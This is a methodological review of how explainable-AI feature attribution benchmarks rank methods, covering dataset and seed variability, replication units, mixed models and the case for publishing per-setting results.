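### Eight image datasets of growing size

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, side with Duan and colleagues. They use eight datasets in three groups:

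| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | Small convolutional network |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet20 |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet18 |

The paper lists 17 explanation methods, though its text mentions 14, and scores each on 256 correctly classified images per dataset. For each metric, it tests whether a method scores better than random attributions.

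On MNIST, most methods beat random on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, where the images were the same size and the network was of the same kind, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and two methods that average over noisy gradients did much worse than the other methods. Results were more similar across the three datasets of large photographs, where methods that highlight coarse regions did well on some metrics and methods that score fine detail did well on others.

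DeepLift and DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLift's attributions over many reference inputs, ranked in opposite orders on ImageNet and MNIST. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP was better for 60% to 80% of images on most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLift was better for most images on almost every metric, and on CIFAR-10 the two performed similarly. A developer would have chosen DeepLift after testing only on MNIST, but DeepSHAP, despite its longer running time, after testing only on ImageNet.

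Even a basic sanity check gave different results on different datasets. The check replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If the explanations stay similar, the method largely ignores what the network learned. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed on MNIST, where its inventors had tested it, but failed on other datasets.

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that practitioners should measure performance for each use case instead of relying on benchmark datasets. Their design doesn't isolate how much of the variation comes from the datasets, because the network changes whenever the image size does. Comparing the MNIST and FashionMNIST results avoids this problem, since both datasets use the same architecture.

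Their results varied less on tabular data. They trained a network with two hidden layers on each of four OpenML datasets, covering income, DNA sequences, satellite measurements and spam. The comparisons with random attributions were very similar on all four, except on two metrics that count how many features it takes to change the predicted class. Four datasets and one kind of network are too few to show that tabular rankings are stable, but the result is a reason not to assume that rankings vary as much on every data type as they do on small images.

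### What alpha measures in that study

Gevaert and colleagues also report that Krippendorff's alpha is low for most metrics. They rank the methods separately on each image and compute alpha from those ranks, as described in an earlier version of *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022). Alpha therefore measures how consistent the rankings are across images from the same dataset, so the low values are not evidence that rankings change between settings.

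They plot the values for every metric and dataset. Alpha is highest for most metrics on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but there is no clear pattern between the medium-sized and large images. In a worked example on ImageNet, they discard any metric with an alpha below 0.3.

An alpha of 0.3 means that the rankings from two images have an average correlation of about 0.3. A ranking based on many images can still be very reliable. If two single rankings correlate at r, a standard formula estimates the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of n rankings as

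nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, this gives 0.99 for 256 images and 0.96 for the 50 images that Klein and colleagues use. A low alpha is therefore a good reason to test many images. It also means that the best method on average may be a poor choice for a particular image, but it isn't evidence that the average ranking would change on another dataset.

### Why the benchmarks reach different conclusions

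| | Duan and colleagues | Klein and colleagues, images |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 8 gradient and backward-pass methods | 17 methods of several kinds |
| Faithfulness metrics | 1, with two removal orders | 11 |
| Settings | 13 | 9 |
| Rankings compared | One for each case | Averages over metrics, and over networks or datasets |
| Test of agreement | Spearman correlation above 0.8 | Size of the differences in average rank |

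The same scores could lead to different conclusions depending only on whether rankings are averaged across metrics before they are compared. Suppose that rankings on single metrics correlate at 0.3 between two datasets. By the formula above, averages over 11 metrics would correlate at just over 0.8, if the metrics vary independently. Duan and colleagues, who compare rankings on single metrics, would correctly report weak agreement, while Klein and colleagues, who compare averages, would correctly report strong agreement.

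The studies also compare different pools of methods. Klein and colleagues found that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift behave very similarly. Duan and colleagues' pool of eight includes all three, so a small change in scores can easily reorder them. Rankings look more stable when a pool includes some clearly bad methods, because those methods come last in every setting.

The remaining difference is how the two studies test agreement. Klein and colleagues' appendix gives each method's average faithfulness rank on each image dataset, which is enough to apply Duan and colleagues' test to their results. The table below compares those ranks by the average number of places a method moves and by Spearman correlation.

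| Datasets | Average change in places | Correlation, all 17 methods | Correlation without LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and RESISC45 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| OCT and RESISC45 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet and OCT | 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Methods move by only one or two places on average, which fits Klein and colleagues' description of the differences as minor. But most of the average ranks lie between 6 and 10, so a move of two places can take a method past half the other methods. None of the correlations reaches 0.8, even though averaging over metrics and networks should have raised them. By the same test, LATEC's image rankings are no more stable than Meta-Rank's.

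These correlations are rough because the published averages are rounded to whole numbers, which creates many ties. Removing the two worst methods from any ranking also tends to lower its correlation with another. The reason to remove LIME and Kernel SHAP here is that they had only ten altered copies to estimate weights for around 200 image patches. They may have ranked near the bottom on all three datasets more because of this same handicap than because of any stable property of the methods.

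Expected Gradients is first or tied for first on all three datasets, with average ranks of 6, 6 and 5, and LIME's average rank is never better than 13. Klein and colleagues are therefore right about the top and bottom of the ranking, but Duan and colleagues are right about the order in between. A practitioner can reasonably reuse a shortlist from one image dataset on another, but has little reason to trust the exact order within it.

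Six methods appear in both benchmarks, so the two overall rankings can also be compared. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift are the top three in both, and the correlation between the rankings is 0.81. But Duan and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, while Klein and colleagues also tested DeiT, a transformer. Without DeiT, gradient × input falls to fourth of the six in Klein and colleagues' ranking, and the correlation drops to 0.35. The agreement therefore depended partly on including a transformer in one benchmark and not in the other.

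### LRP on nearly the same settings

LRP is a good test of how much the setting explains differences in rankings, because two comparisons with similar settings rank it differently. Klein and colleagues, who introduced LATEC, and Guo and colleagues, who introduced DeepFaith, both use ImageNet and OCT with a ResNet, an EfficientNet and DeiT. Eight of the ten metrics in the DeepFaith comparison are also among LATEC's faithfulness metrics.

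| Comparison | LRP on convolutional networks | LRP on DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 11.5 of 14 | 16.5 of 17 |
| Guo and colleagues | second or third of 15 in all four settings | near the bottom of 15 |

LRP does worse on DeiT in both comparisons, so architecture matters. The reason Klein and colleagues offer is that LRP no longer keeps total relevance constant from layer to layer in transformers, and that they had to use a different propagation rule there.

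Architecture doesn't explain the disagreement about convolutional networks. The choice of datasets probably doesn't either. Only Klein and colleagues include RESISC45, but LRP's average faithfulness rank in LATEC is 13 on that dataset, compared with 13 on ImageNet and 10 on OCT. Nor does the choice of metrics explain it, since LRP places between 11th and 15th in LATEC's image ranking on the eight shared metrics. Its only good result is first place on sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same predicted class.

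The remaining differences are in how each group ran LRP and scored the explanations. LRP is a family of propagation rules, and Klein and colleagues use two of them on convolutional networks. They also keep only positive attributions. In LATEC, LRP ranks first on all three complexity metrics for images because it puts nearly all the weight on very few pixels. Klein and colleagues suggest that this small set misses important features, which lowers LRP's faithfulness.

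Feature size may matter too. If most pixels have attributions near zero, a deletion test removes them in an almost arbitrary order after the first few steps. Adding up the attributions within larger patches would give a more meaningful order. DeepFaith's explanations score 196 patches, and if Guo and colleagues also scored LRP in patches, that could account for part of the gap. Scoring several versions of LRP both by pixel and by patch, on the same network and images, would test this.

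Duan and colleagues' results fall in between, with LRP fifth of eight on their leaderboard. Its rank on ImageNet depends heavily on which convolutional network they explain. Whether LRP is faithful therefore depends on the network, the propagation rule and the size of the features. The name "LRP" may also refer to different methods in different tables.

### Why some variation is to be expected

No fixed order of methods should hold for every network. Suppose, for example, that a model computes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero, and occlusion that replaces one feature at a time with zero all give feature i an attribution of wᵢxᵢ, so the three methods tie on every metric.

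The methods can differ only when the model isn't a weighted sum of its inputs. Their ranking then depends on how the network deviates from a weighted sum, which results from its architecture, data and training. The ranking also varies with the dependence between features, as in the reversal between SHAP and partial dependence.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns methods with two properties:

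- completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction
- linearity, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, a method with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

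Two invented models with a single feature x show how this can happen. For both, we explain the prediction at x = 1 relative to a reference of x = 0.

- Model 1 computes x, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model 2 computes 3x up to x = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and 2 − x after that. It also equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1.

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both models, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the prediction of model 1 and lowers that of model 2. A user can't tell from the attribution which will happen. They can tell from the plain gradient, which is 1 for model 1 and −1 for model 2. But the gradient of model 2 would mislead someone who wanted to know whether moving x from 0 to 1 had raised the prediction.

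The theorem is a limited explanation for unstable rankings. It shows that completeness and linearity alone don't guarantee that a method will answer this kind of question well on every network. But it describes what can happen when nothing restricts the model, and the problem may be much smaller in the networks people actually train. It also doesn't cover methods that lack either property, such as plain gradients, or establish how often two methods will swap places. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then, where possible, answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For the two models above, one extra prediction at x = 1.01 would be enough.

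## Random seeds and what counts as an independent result

The ranking of explanation methods can change even when the dataset, architecture and metric stay the same, because most experiments involve random choices. Repeating an experiment with new seeds shows how much those choices matter. It can't show what would happen on another dataset, although researchers sometimes analyse repeated runs as if it could.

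### Four sources of randomness

Chance can enter a benchmark at four points:

- The data split determines which examples train the classifier and which ones test it.
- Training depends on the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.
- The explanation method may sample, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do.
- The metric may sample too, as Faithfulness Correlation does.

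A paper that reports "five seeds" may have varied any of these. The table shows what each kind of repeat changes, assuming the experimenter also uses new seeds for all later steps.

| What the experimenter repeats | Data split | Training | Explanation | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the same explanations | same | same | same | new |
| Explaining the same classifier | same | same | new | new |
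| Retraining on the same split | same | new | new | new |
| Everything, from a new split | new | new | new | new |
| Explaining several checkpoints of one training run | same | same run | new | new |

Many image benchmarks use pretrained networks, so their seeds can vary only the last two columns. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* uses four training seeds but a single data split.

To measure one source of variation, an experimenter changes its seed and holds the others fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for predictive performance on five tasks with images, text and proteins, using 200 seeds for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. *Illusion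 of Explainability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network that identifies crops from satellite images. The network's scores varied about twice as much between divisions of the data as between seeds. Both results are about classifiers, and the proportions could differ for explanation methods.

Varying only the starting weights therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bouthillier and colleagues averaged up to 100 runs of this kind. At best, the average was as precise as the average of two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning of the training settings. The runs had too much in common. If k results each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

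σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k

The second term doesn't shrink towards zero as k grows, so checkpoints of one run, such as those Duan and colleagues compared, can't replace runs with different seeds. If scores from four checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.85σ², compared with 0.25σ² for four independent runs. Adding more checkpoints couldn't bring it below 0.8σ².

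### One prediction, five SHAP explanations

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retraining from the effect of sampling inside the explanation method. They trained five kinds of classifier, from decision trees to FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data), on four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income (census records) and Give Me Some Credit.

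SHAP needs values for the features it treats as missing, and it takes them from a background sample, here 100 rows of the training data. Hwang and colleagues ran two experiments:

1. They retrained the classifier with different seeds and left the explainer's settings alone.
2. They kept one trained classifier and drew a new background sample for each run.

Each experiment produced five explanations of every test prediction, which were compared in pairs. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than new background samples did on the two small tables, German Credit (988 rows) and Diabetes (392). New background samples caused more on the two large tables, which have about 45,000 rows each. A plausible reason is that a classifier's behaviour varies more between training runs when it has little training data.

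For German Credit, some of the disagreement after retraining may come from Kernel SHAP's sampling. With 16 features, the method can't try every combination, so it samples them, and the seed didn't control that step.

The table gives the results of the second experiment for FT-Transformer. The classifier and the prediction were the same in every comparison.

| Dataset | Pairs with different top three features | Pairs with a different top feature |
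|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

For 68% of the people in the Give Me Some Credit test set, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. One German Credit applicant, whom the classifier gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, got two explanations with no top-three features in common. The median applicant, by contrast, had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

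Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the attributions from two runs. The share of pairs whose distance exceeded their threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and classifier. The order of the features can still change when their attributions are close together. Suppose one run gives four features attributions of 0.060, 0.055, 0.050 and 0.048, and another run swaps the last two values. The distance between the runs is only about 0.003, but a customer who receives the top three reasons for a decision gets a different third reason.

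The contrast between 0% and 49% also depends on the thresholds. A distance counted only if it exceeded the typical distance between two random allocations of the same total attribution. For Give Me Some Credit, this threshold is about 0.125 by the published formula, whereas explanations from random background samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training data. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that any change exceeded it. The instability is still real, because the counts of changed top features don't depend on a threshold.

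Increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top three features on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. However, agreement between runs doesn't rule out an error they all share. Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres also made the runs agree, but for the decision tree, the top three features differed from those computed with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows.

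### From unstable explanations to unstable rankings

A benchmark averages scores over many predictions, which removes much of this noise. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) tried three seeds and found that the insertion and deletion scores of most methods barely changed. Average feature importance can be stable too. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP's feature rankings on elite football data had a mean correlation between training seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for a small neural network.

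The effect of retraining on explanations depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 text classifiers on each dataset and kept those with statistically indistinguishable accuracy. They explained the classifiers with LRP, which involves no sampling, so any disagreement between explanations had to come from training. They correlated each classifier's explanation with the average explanation from the others.

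When every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the classifier had to tell which, the explanations agreed almost perfectly. When one class had "John" and the other had no such name, the correlation for the class without a name fell to about 0.7, because there was no single word to highlight. Explanations were also more stable for sorting scientific abstracts by subject than for separating news from opinion in press articles. These two tasks differ in language, text length and difficulty, so the cause isn't clear.

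Explanation methods also differ in how sensitive they are to retraining. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures how far each gene's attribution rank moves between training seeds, where unrelated rankings would give 0.278. With one of its two gene networks, typical values are 0.09 to 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.12 to 0.16 for DeepSHAP. A comparison based on one training run is therefore less reliable for some methods than for others.

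### Three runs per network on silicon wafers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, published a deletion score for every seed, so readers can check their claim that the ranking is stable. They trained four networks to classify defect patterns on silicon wafers and explained each with the method that best suited its architecture, so the ranking compares network–method pairs. Each score is an average over about 200 images, and lower is better.

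| Network and method | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | – | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | – | 0.413 | 0.444 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | – | 0.486 | 0.512 | 0.485 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | – | 0.544 | 0.514 | 0.519 |

The table lists four seeds, but each network has only three scores, and only seeds 123 and 456 cover all four networks. With seed 42, Swin-Tiny failed to learn, reaching a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 23%, compared with 81% to 84% in its other runs. Jia and colleagues reported that they replaced that run with one using seed 7. The replacement is reasonable if the claim is about networks that train successfully, though the scores then omit the one Swin-Tiny run in four that failed.

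They describe the order as unambiguous at every seed. This is fair for first place, because every score for ViT-Tiny is at least 0.19 better than every other score in the table. Swin-Tiny's second place also looks secure. But ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are only 0.002 apart at seed 123. Their average difference is 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.067 when each training run counts as one observation. Even if the two were equally good, the same one would score better in all three runs a quarter of the time.

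The two complete seeds rank all four networks in the same order. Two random orders would match one time in 24, but ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny lead by such wide margins that only the last two places are in doubt, and those would match by chance half the time.

Those rankings may not matter much. When Jia and colleagues removed pixels in random order with seed 42, the scores were 0.498 on ResNet18 and 0.508 on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and 0.544, so it was not clearly better than chance on either network.

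Changing the experiment had a much larger effect than changing the seed. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 moved from third place to first and ViT-Tiny fell from first to third. ViT-Tiny also came last on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, although there they ran each network only once and started from pretrained weights. The three runs support ViT-Tiny's first place on wafer maps with removed pixels set to zero, but more runs in that setting wouldn't have predicted its fall under blurring or on MVTec AD.

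With so few seeds, the individual results are more informative than a p-value. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers, reports the results for each of its three seeds. Training on majority-vote answers raised accuracy by 0.040 with the first seed but lowered it by 0.028 and 0.010 with the other two, so using only the first seed would have led the paper to report an improvement.

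### The unit of replication

The unit of replication is whatever counts as one independent observation. Biologists often have to identify this unit when they treat pregnant animals and measure the offspring. Ten pups from one litter share a mother, so they count as one result when measuring the treatment's effect. Counting them as ten is called pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined a random sample of studies that treated parents and measured offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies, and only 22% had clearly used the right unit.

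*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends finding the level at which an experiment draws its conditions afresh. For explanation benchmarks, that level depends on the claim:

| Claim about an explanation method | Unit of replication |
|---|---|
| It does better on new inputs to this trained classifier | Input |
| It does better in this setting after retraining | Training run |
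| It does better on new datasets | Dataset |

Suppose a paper compares methods A and B on five datasets, with 20 seeds on each. A's average lead is 0.04. Its lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between seeds on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 0.02. The following leads fit this description:

| Dataset | A's average lead over 20 seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.17 |
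| 2 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.04 |
| 4 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.08 |

An analyst who treats the 100 runs as independent gets a standard error of about √(0.10² + 0.02²)/√100 = 0.010. A's lead is then four standard errors from zero, which looks like very strong evidence.

But the paper has only five datasets. With the dataset as the unit of analysis, the standard error is √(0.10²/5 + 0.02²/100) = 0.045. The lead is then less than one standard error from zero, with a p-value of 0.42 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.16.

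More seeds would barely help, as the table shows.

| Datasets | Seeds on each | Total runs | Standard error for new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.0448 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0447 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.0322 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.0317 |

Ten datasets with one seed each give a more precise estimate than five datasets with a thousand seeds each. The paper would need about 27 datasets for an average lead of 0.04 to be significant at the 5% level.

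The seeds are still useful for claims about each setting. On a single dataset, 20 seeds give a standard error of 0.02/√20 = 0.0045, so all five leads in the example are clearly different from zero. This is strong evidence that A is better on datasets 1 to 3 and B on datasets 4 and 5, but it doesn't show which would be better on a sixth. A claim about new datasets has to be based on results across datasets, however many seeds were run on each.

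Selbæk and Hammer followed this rule by counting each dataset once, although they had 2,000 evaluation results.

### Analysing seeds and datasets together

The simplest correct analysis averages the seeds on each dataset and then analyses the five averages. A mixed model does the same job when the numbers of seeds are unequal or when an experiment has more levels. For A's lead on dataset d with seed s, it is

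lead = μ + u(d) + e(d, s)

μ is the average lead over all the datasets of interest, u(d) is how much dataset d differs from that average, and e(d, s) is the variation between seeds. Fitting the model gives estimates of τ and σ, the standard deviations of u and e. With D datasets and S seeds on each, the standard error of μ is √(τ²/D + σ²/(DS)), the formula used in the worked example. Adding more seeds per dataset reduces only the second term.

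An experimenter who models the methods' scores, instead of the difference between them, needs a dataset effect that varies by method as well as one shared by all methods. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares prediction methods, gives each dataset a shared effect that raises or lowers every method's score equally. This accounts for some datasets being harder than others, but it cancels out when one method's score is subtracted from another's. A model of repeated runs with only this dataset effect would therefore treat 20 seeds on one dataset as 20 independent comparisons.

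The missing term is an effect for each combination of method and dataset. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes the equivalent effect for 54 language models on nine benchmarks and notes that such effects can change rankings even when the models' average performance stays the same.

Mixed models can also separate the sources of randomness. In tests of agents that navigate maps, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates separate variances for the training seed, the map, their combination, and repeated runs of the same trained agent. An explanation benchmark could do the same by retraining each classifier several times and explaining each trained version several times.

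A two-level bootstrap needs fewer assumptions about how the results are distributed. For the example, it works as follows:

1. Draw five datasets at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each dataset drawn, draw 20 of its runs with replacement.
3. Average the runs for each dataset, then average the five results.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

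*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure for texts by the same author, where authors take the place of datasets. The experimenter can also recompute the average ranks in each sample and count how often each method comes first.

The bootstrap underestimates uncertainty when there are very few datasets. In the example, it gives a standard error of 0.040 instead of 0.045, and an interval from about −0.04 to 0.12, much narrower than the interval from −0.08 to 0.16 above. Both intervals include zero, but the wider one is safer with five datasets.

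The interval also reflects variation only in what the experimenter resamples. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) resamples seeds and test cases but keeps its 24 test functions fixed, and labels its intervals accordingly. For one comparison, it reports an interval from −0.100 to 0.621 and concludes that the functions differ too much to tell whether the result would hold on others.

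### When the datasets aren't a random sample

All this assumes that the datasets are a random sample from some population, and benchmark datasets rarely are. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) states that such tests assume unbiased selection. A critic could argue that without unbiased selection, a standard error for "new datasets" has no clear meaning, and that experimenters should treat their datasets as fixed and rely on variation across seeds.

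Treating the datasets as fixed is valid if the claim is only about those datasets. In the example, the standard error of A's average lead on these five is 0.02/√100 = 0.002, so the lead of 0.04 is well established. The pooled analysis's standard error of 0.010 is five times too large for a claim about these five datasets and less than a quarter of the right size for a claim about new ones.

But most readers have a dataset that isn't in the benchmark, so treating the datasets as fixed doesn't help them. They need to know how much A's lead varies from one dataset to another, and the best available evidence is how much it varies among the datasets tested. Because those datasets weren't chosen at random, the wider interval is less trustworthy, but that doesn't justify going back to the narrow one.

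The direction of the error depends on how the experimenters chose the datasets. If they picked five similar credit tables, the leads will probably vary less than they would across tabular data in general, so even the wider interval will be too narrow. If they deliberately picked very different datasets, it may be too wide. If they dropped datasets on which A lost, the average itself is biased, and a standard error can't correct for that.

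Adding datasets doesn't remove the problem either. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) says that comparison studies often include up to 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few given how much performance varies between datasets. It adds that a method that does well in many comparisons may still do badly on a particular dataset.

Experimenters can check whether a result depends on one dataset by leaving out each dataset in turn and recalculating the average. This check requires no assumption about sampling. Without dataset 1, A's average lead falls from 0.04 to less than 0.01, so the lead depends almost entirely on that dataset.

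## The case for reporting every setting

Readers can leave out a dataset and recalculate an average only if the paper gives the result for each dataset. The argument for publishing those results has four premises:

1. Readers use benchmarks to choose a method for their own setting.
2. The ranking of methods can differ between settings.
3. Readers can't work out the result for each setting from an average.
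4. Experimenters already have these results when they calculate the average.

If all four hold, a paper that publishes only the average withholds what its readers need and saves almost nothing by doing so.

### What readers want from a benchmark

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) had the kind of problem the first premise describes. In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, they wanted to explain a network that predicts from PET and CT scans how likely a patient's cancer is to return. The LATEC benchmark recommends Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations, but when they tested 13 methods on their own network, it had the best average rank for robustness and the second worst for faithfulness.

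Other readers have no particular setting in mind and can reasonably ask for a single answer. A reviewer may want to know whether a new method improves on existing ones, and a software developer may need a default method for users whose data they will never see.

Full results help even readers who want a short answer, because an average depends on how much weight each setting gets. A developer whose users mostly work with tabular data can give the tabular settings more weight, but only if the paper reports them separately. A short answer can also recommend different methods for different models. "Use A for boosted trees and B for neural networks" is nearly as brief as "use B", and more useful if it's true.

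### What an average loses

The second premise requires only that rankings differ widely between some settings, and even the benchmarks that find rankings fairly stable report exceptions. On retina scans, for example, Kernel SHAP ranked 2nd of 15 methods with one network and 13th with two others.

The third premise follows from arithmetic, since an average rank of 3 over three settings could come from places 3, 3 and 3 or from places 1, 1 and 7. A standard deviation would distinguish the two, but readers still wouldn't know whether the seventh place came from the setting most like theirs. The exceptions are the best and worst possible averages. For example, a method with an average rank of 1 must have come first in every setting.

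Publishing every setting does make selective reading easier. If nine methods were equally good, chance alone would decide their order in each of 12 settings. Any given method would then have a 76% chance of coming first at least once, and its supporters could quote that result.

Publishing only a summary doesn't prevent selection, because authors can still choose which results to include. Elangovan and Ting warn that a paper could report InceptionV3's stability under LayerCAM and omit its lower score under Grad-CAM++. With a full table, readers can see when a method won only one of 12 settings. Authors can also name their main comparison before they see any scores, which makes it harder to present a lucky win as the main result.

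### What full results cost

The fourth premise holds for every setting the experimenters ran. *VARSHAP* reports using about 1,000 CPU hours to calculate its rankings and another 200 to tune the metrics. Publishing the scores behind the rankings would have taken no further computation.

Long tables are hard to read, but they can go in an appendix or a data file. Guo and colleagues put 144 average ranks in their main table and about 1,440 scores in the appendix. Most readers will look at one column of the main table and perhaps one table in the appendix.

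Experimenters can also publish the explanations themselves. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish metrics that need only a finished explanation, such as deletion, from those that require running the explanation method again, such as Max-Sensitivity. Eleven of the 13 metrics they list need only the explanation, so other researchers with access to the model and data could apply them to saved explanations years later.

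The premise doesn't cover repeated runs, because results for new seeds don't exist until someone runs the experiments. Running everything in *VARSHAP* with five seeds instead of one would add about 4,000 CPU hours of scoring, but training all its models took less than 4 hours. Dividing the same total number of explanations among five training runs would hardly change the scoring time and would add less than 16 hours of training.

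This division also gives a more precise average. With N explanations in total, the variance from retraining and from the choice of inputs is

σ²(training)/5 + σ²(inputs)/N

With a single training run, the first term would be five times as large. The saving disappears when training takes a lot of computation, as it does for large image networks. In that case, experimenters can at least repeat the random steps in the explanation methods and metrics, and state that they didn't retrain the network.

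### When a single average is enough

An average can be a better guide than the result for the reader's own setting if that result is very noisy. Suppose the reader wants to know A's lead over B in one of the benchmark's settings. A standard estimate combines the two sources:

estimate = average lead + w × (lead in this setting − average lead)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/S)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true lead across settings, σ is the standard deviation across seeds within a setting, and S is the number of seeds.

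| τ | σ | Seeds | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |

In the first row, readers should rely almost entirely on the result for their own setting, while in the last row they need little beyond the average. But estimating τ requires results for separate settings, so researchers have to examine the full results before they can justify reporting only the average, and they may as well publish those results.

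An average is also enough when one method performs best in every setting, or when the question is about average performance. For example, a developer who can offer only one default and expects users to be spread evenly across the benchmark's settings should choose the method with the best average performance.

### A repeated table in DeepFaith

Full tables also let readers find mistakes. In the August 2025 version of the DeepFaith paper, the appendix table for ImageNet with DeiT repeats all 150 scores from the table for OCT with EfficientNet. The only visible difference is that one score is written as 0.72 in one table and 0.720 in the other.

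The main table gives DeepFaith an average rank of 4.4 on ImageNet with DeiT, but the appendix gives 2.9, which is its rank on OCT with EfficientNet. Another experiment in the paper, which removes parts of DeepFaith's training to see how much they matter, shows that the repeated scores belong to OCT with EfficientNet. It lists DeepFaith's faithfulness correlation as 0.060 in that setting, matching the repeated table, and as 0.026 on ImageNet with DeiT.

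The most likely explanation is a copying error in the appendix. The main table has different average ranks for the two settings, so Guo and colleagues presumably calculated them from the correct scores. But readers can't check that DeepFaith beat Grad-CAM++ by 4.4 to 4.9 on ImageNet with DeiT, because the scores of all 14 competing methods are missing.

DeepFaith's own scores for this setting, from the separate experiment, have another problem. The deletion and region perturbation scores should add up to the same total for every explainer, but the totals for the three versions of DeepFaith in that experiment are 0.613, 0.641 and 0.753. On OCT with DeiT, the three totals agree to within 0.004. Either the three versions explained different ImageNet photographs or some of the scores are wrong.

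*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presented a later version of DeepFaith at ICLR. The slides summarise the same 12 tasks by average rank and contain no full score tables, so they don't show whether the appendix was corrected.

Readers could not have found the same mistake in a paper that published only average ranks, so it would be unfair to judge this paper more harshly than that one. Authors can prevent most copying errors by publishing one data file and generating every table from it.

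### What two other papers let readers infer

*VARSHAP* tests eight versions: three of VARSHAP, two of Kernel SHAP and three of LIME. The three datasets contain small images of digits, measurements of wines, and voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. Each dataset is paired with two neural networks and a random forest, which makes nine settings. The paper reports each version's average overall and for each metric, but not its results in each setting.

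VARSHAP did well over this mixture, with overall average ranks of 3.39 to 3.64, compared with 5.51 to 5.81 for LIME. But readers can't tell whether it did better on digits or wines, or on networks or forests. They also can't tell how well the models predict, which matters because two of the three forests have only 20 trees, each at most four levels deep.

The averages for each metric are more informative. The paper calculates three faithfulness metrics twice, once replacing removed features with random values and once with a "black" baseline. Averaging each set of three gives:

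| Version | Random replacement | Black replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, background data | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| VARSHAP, σ = 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
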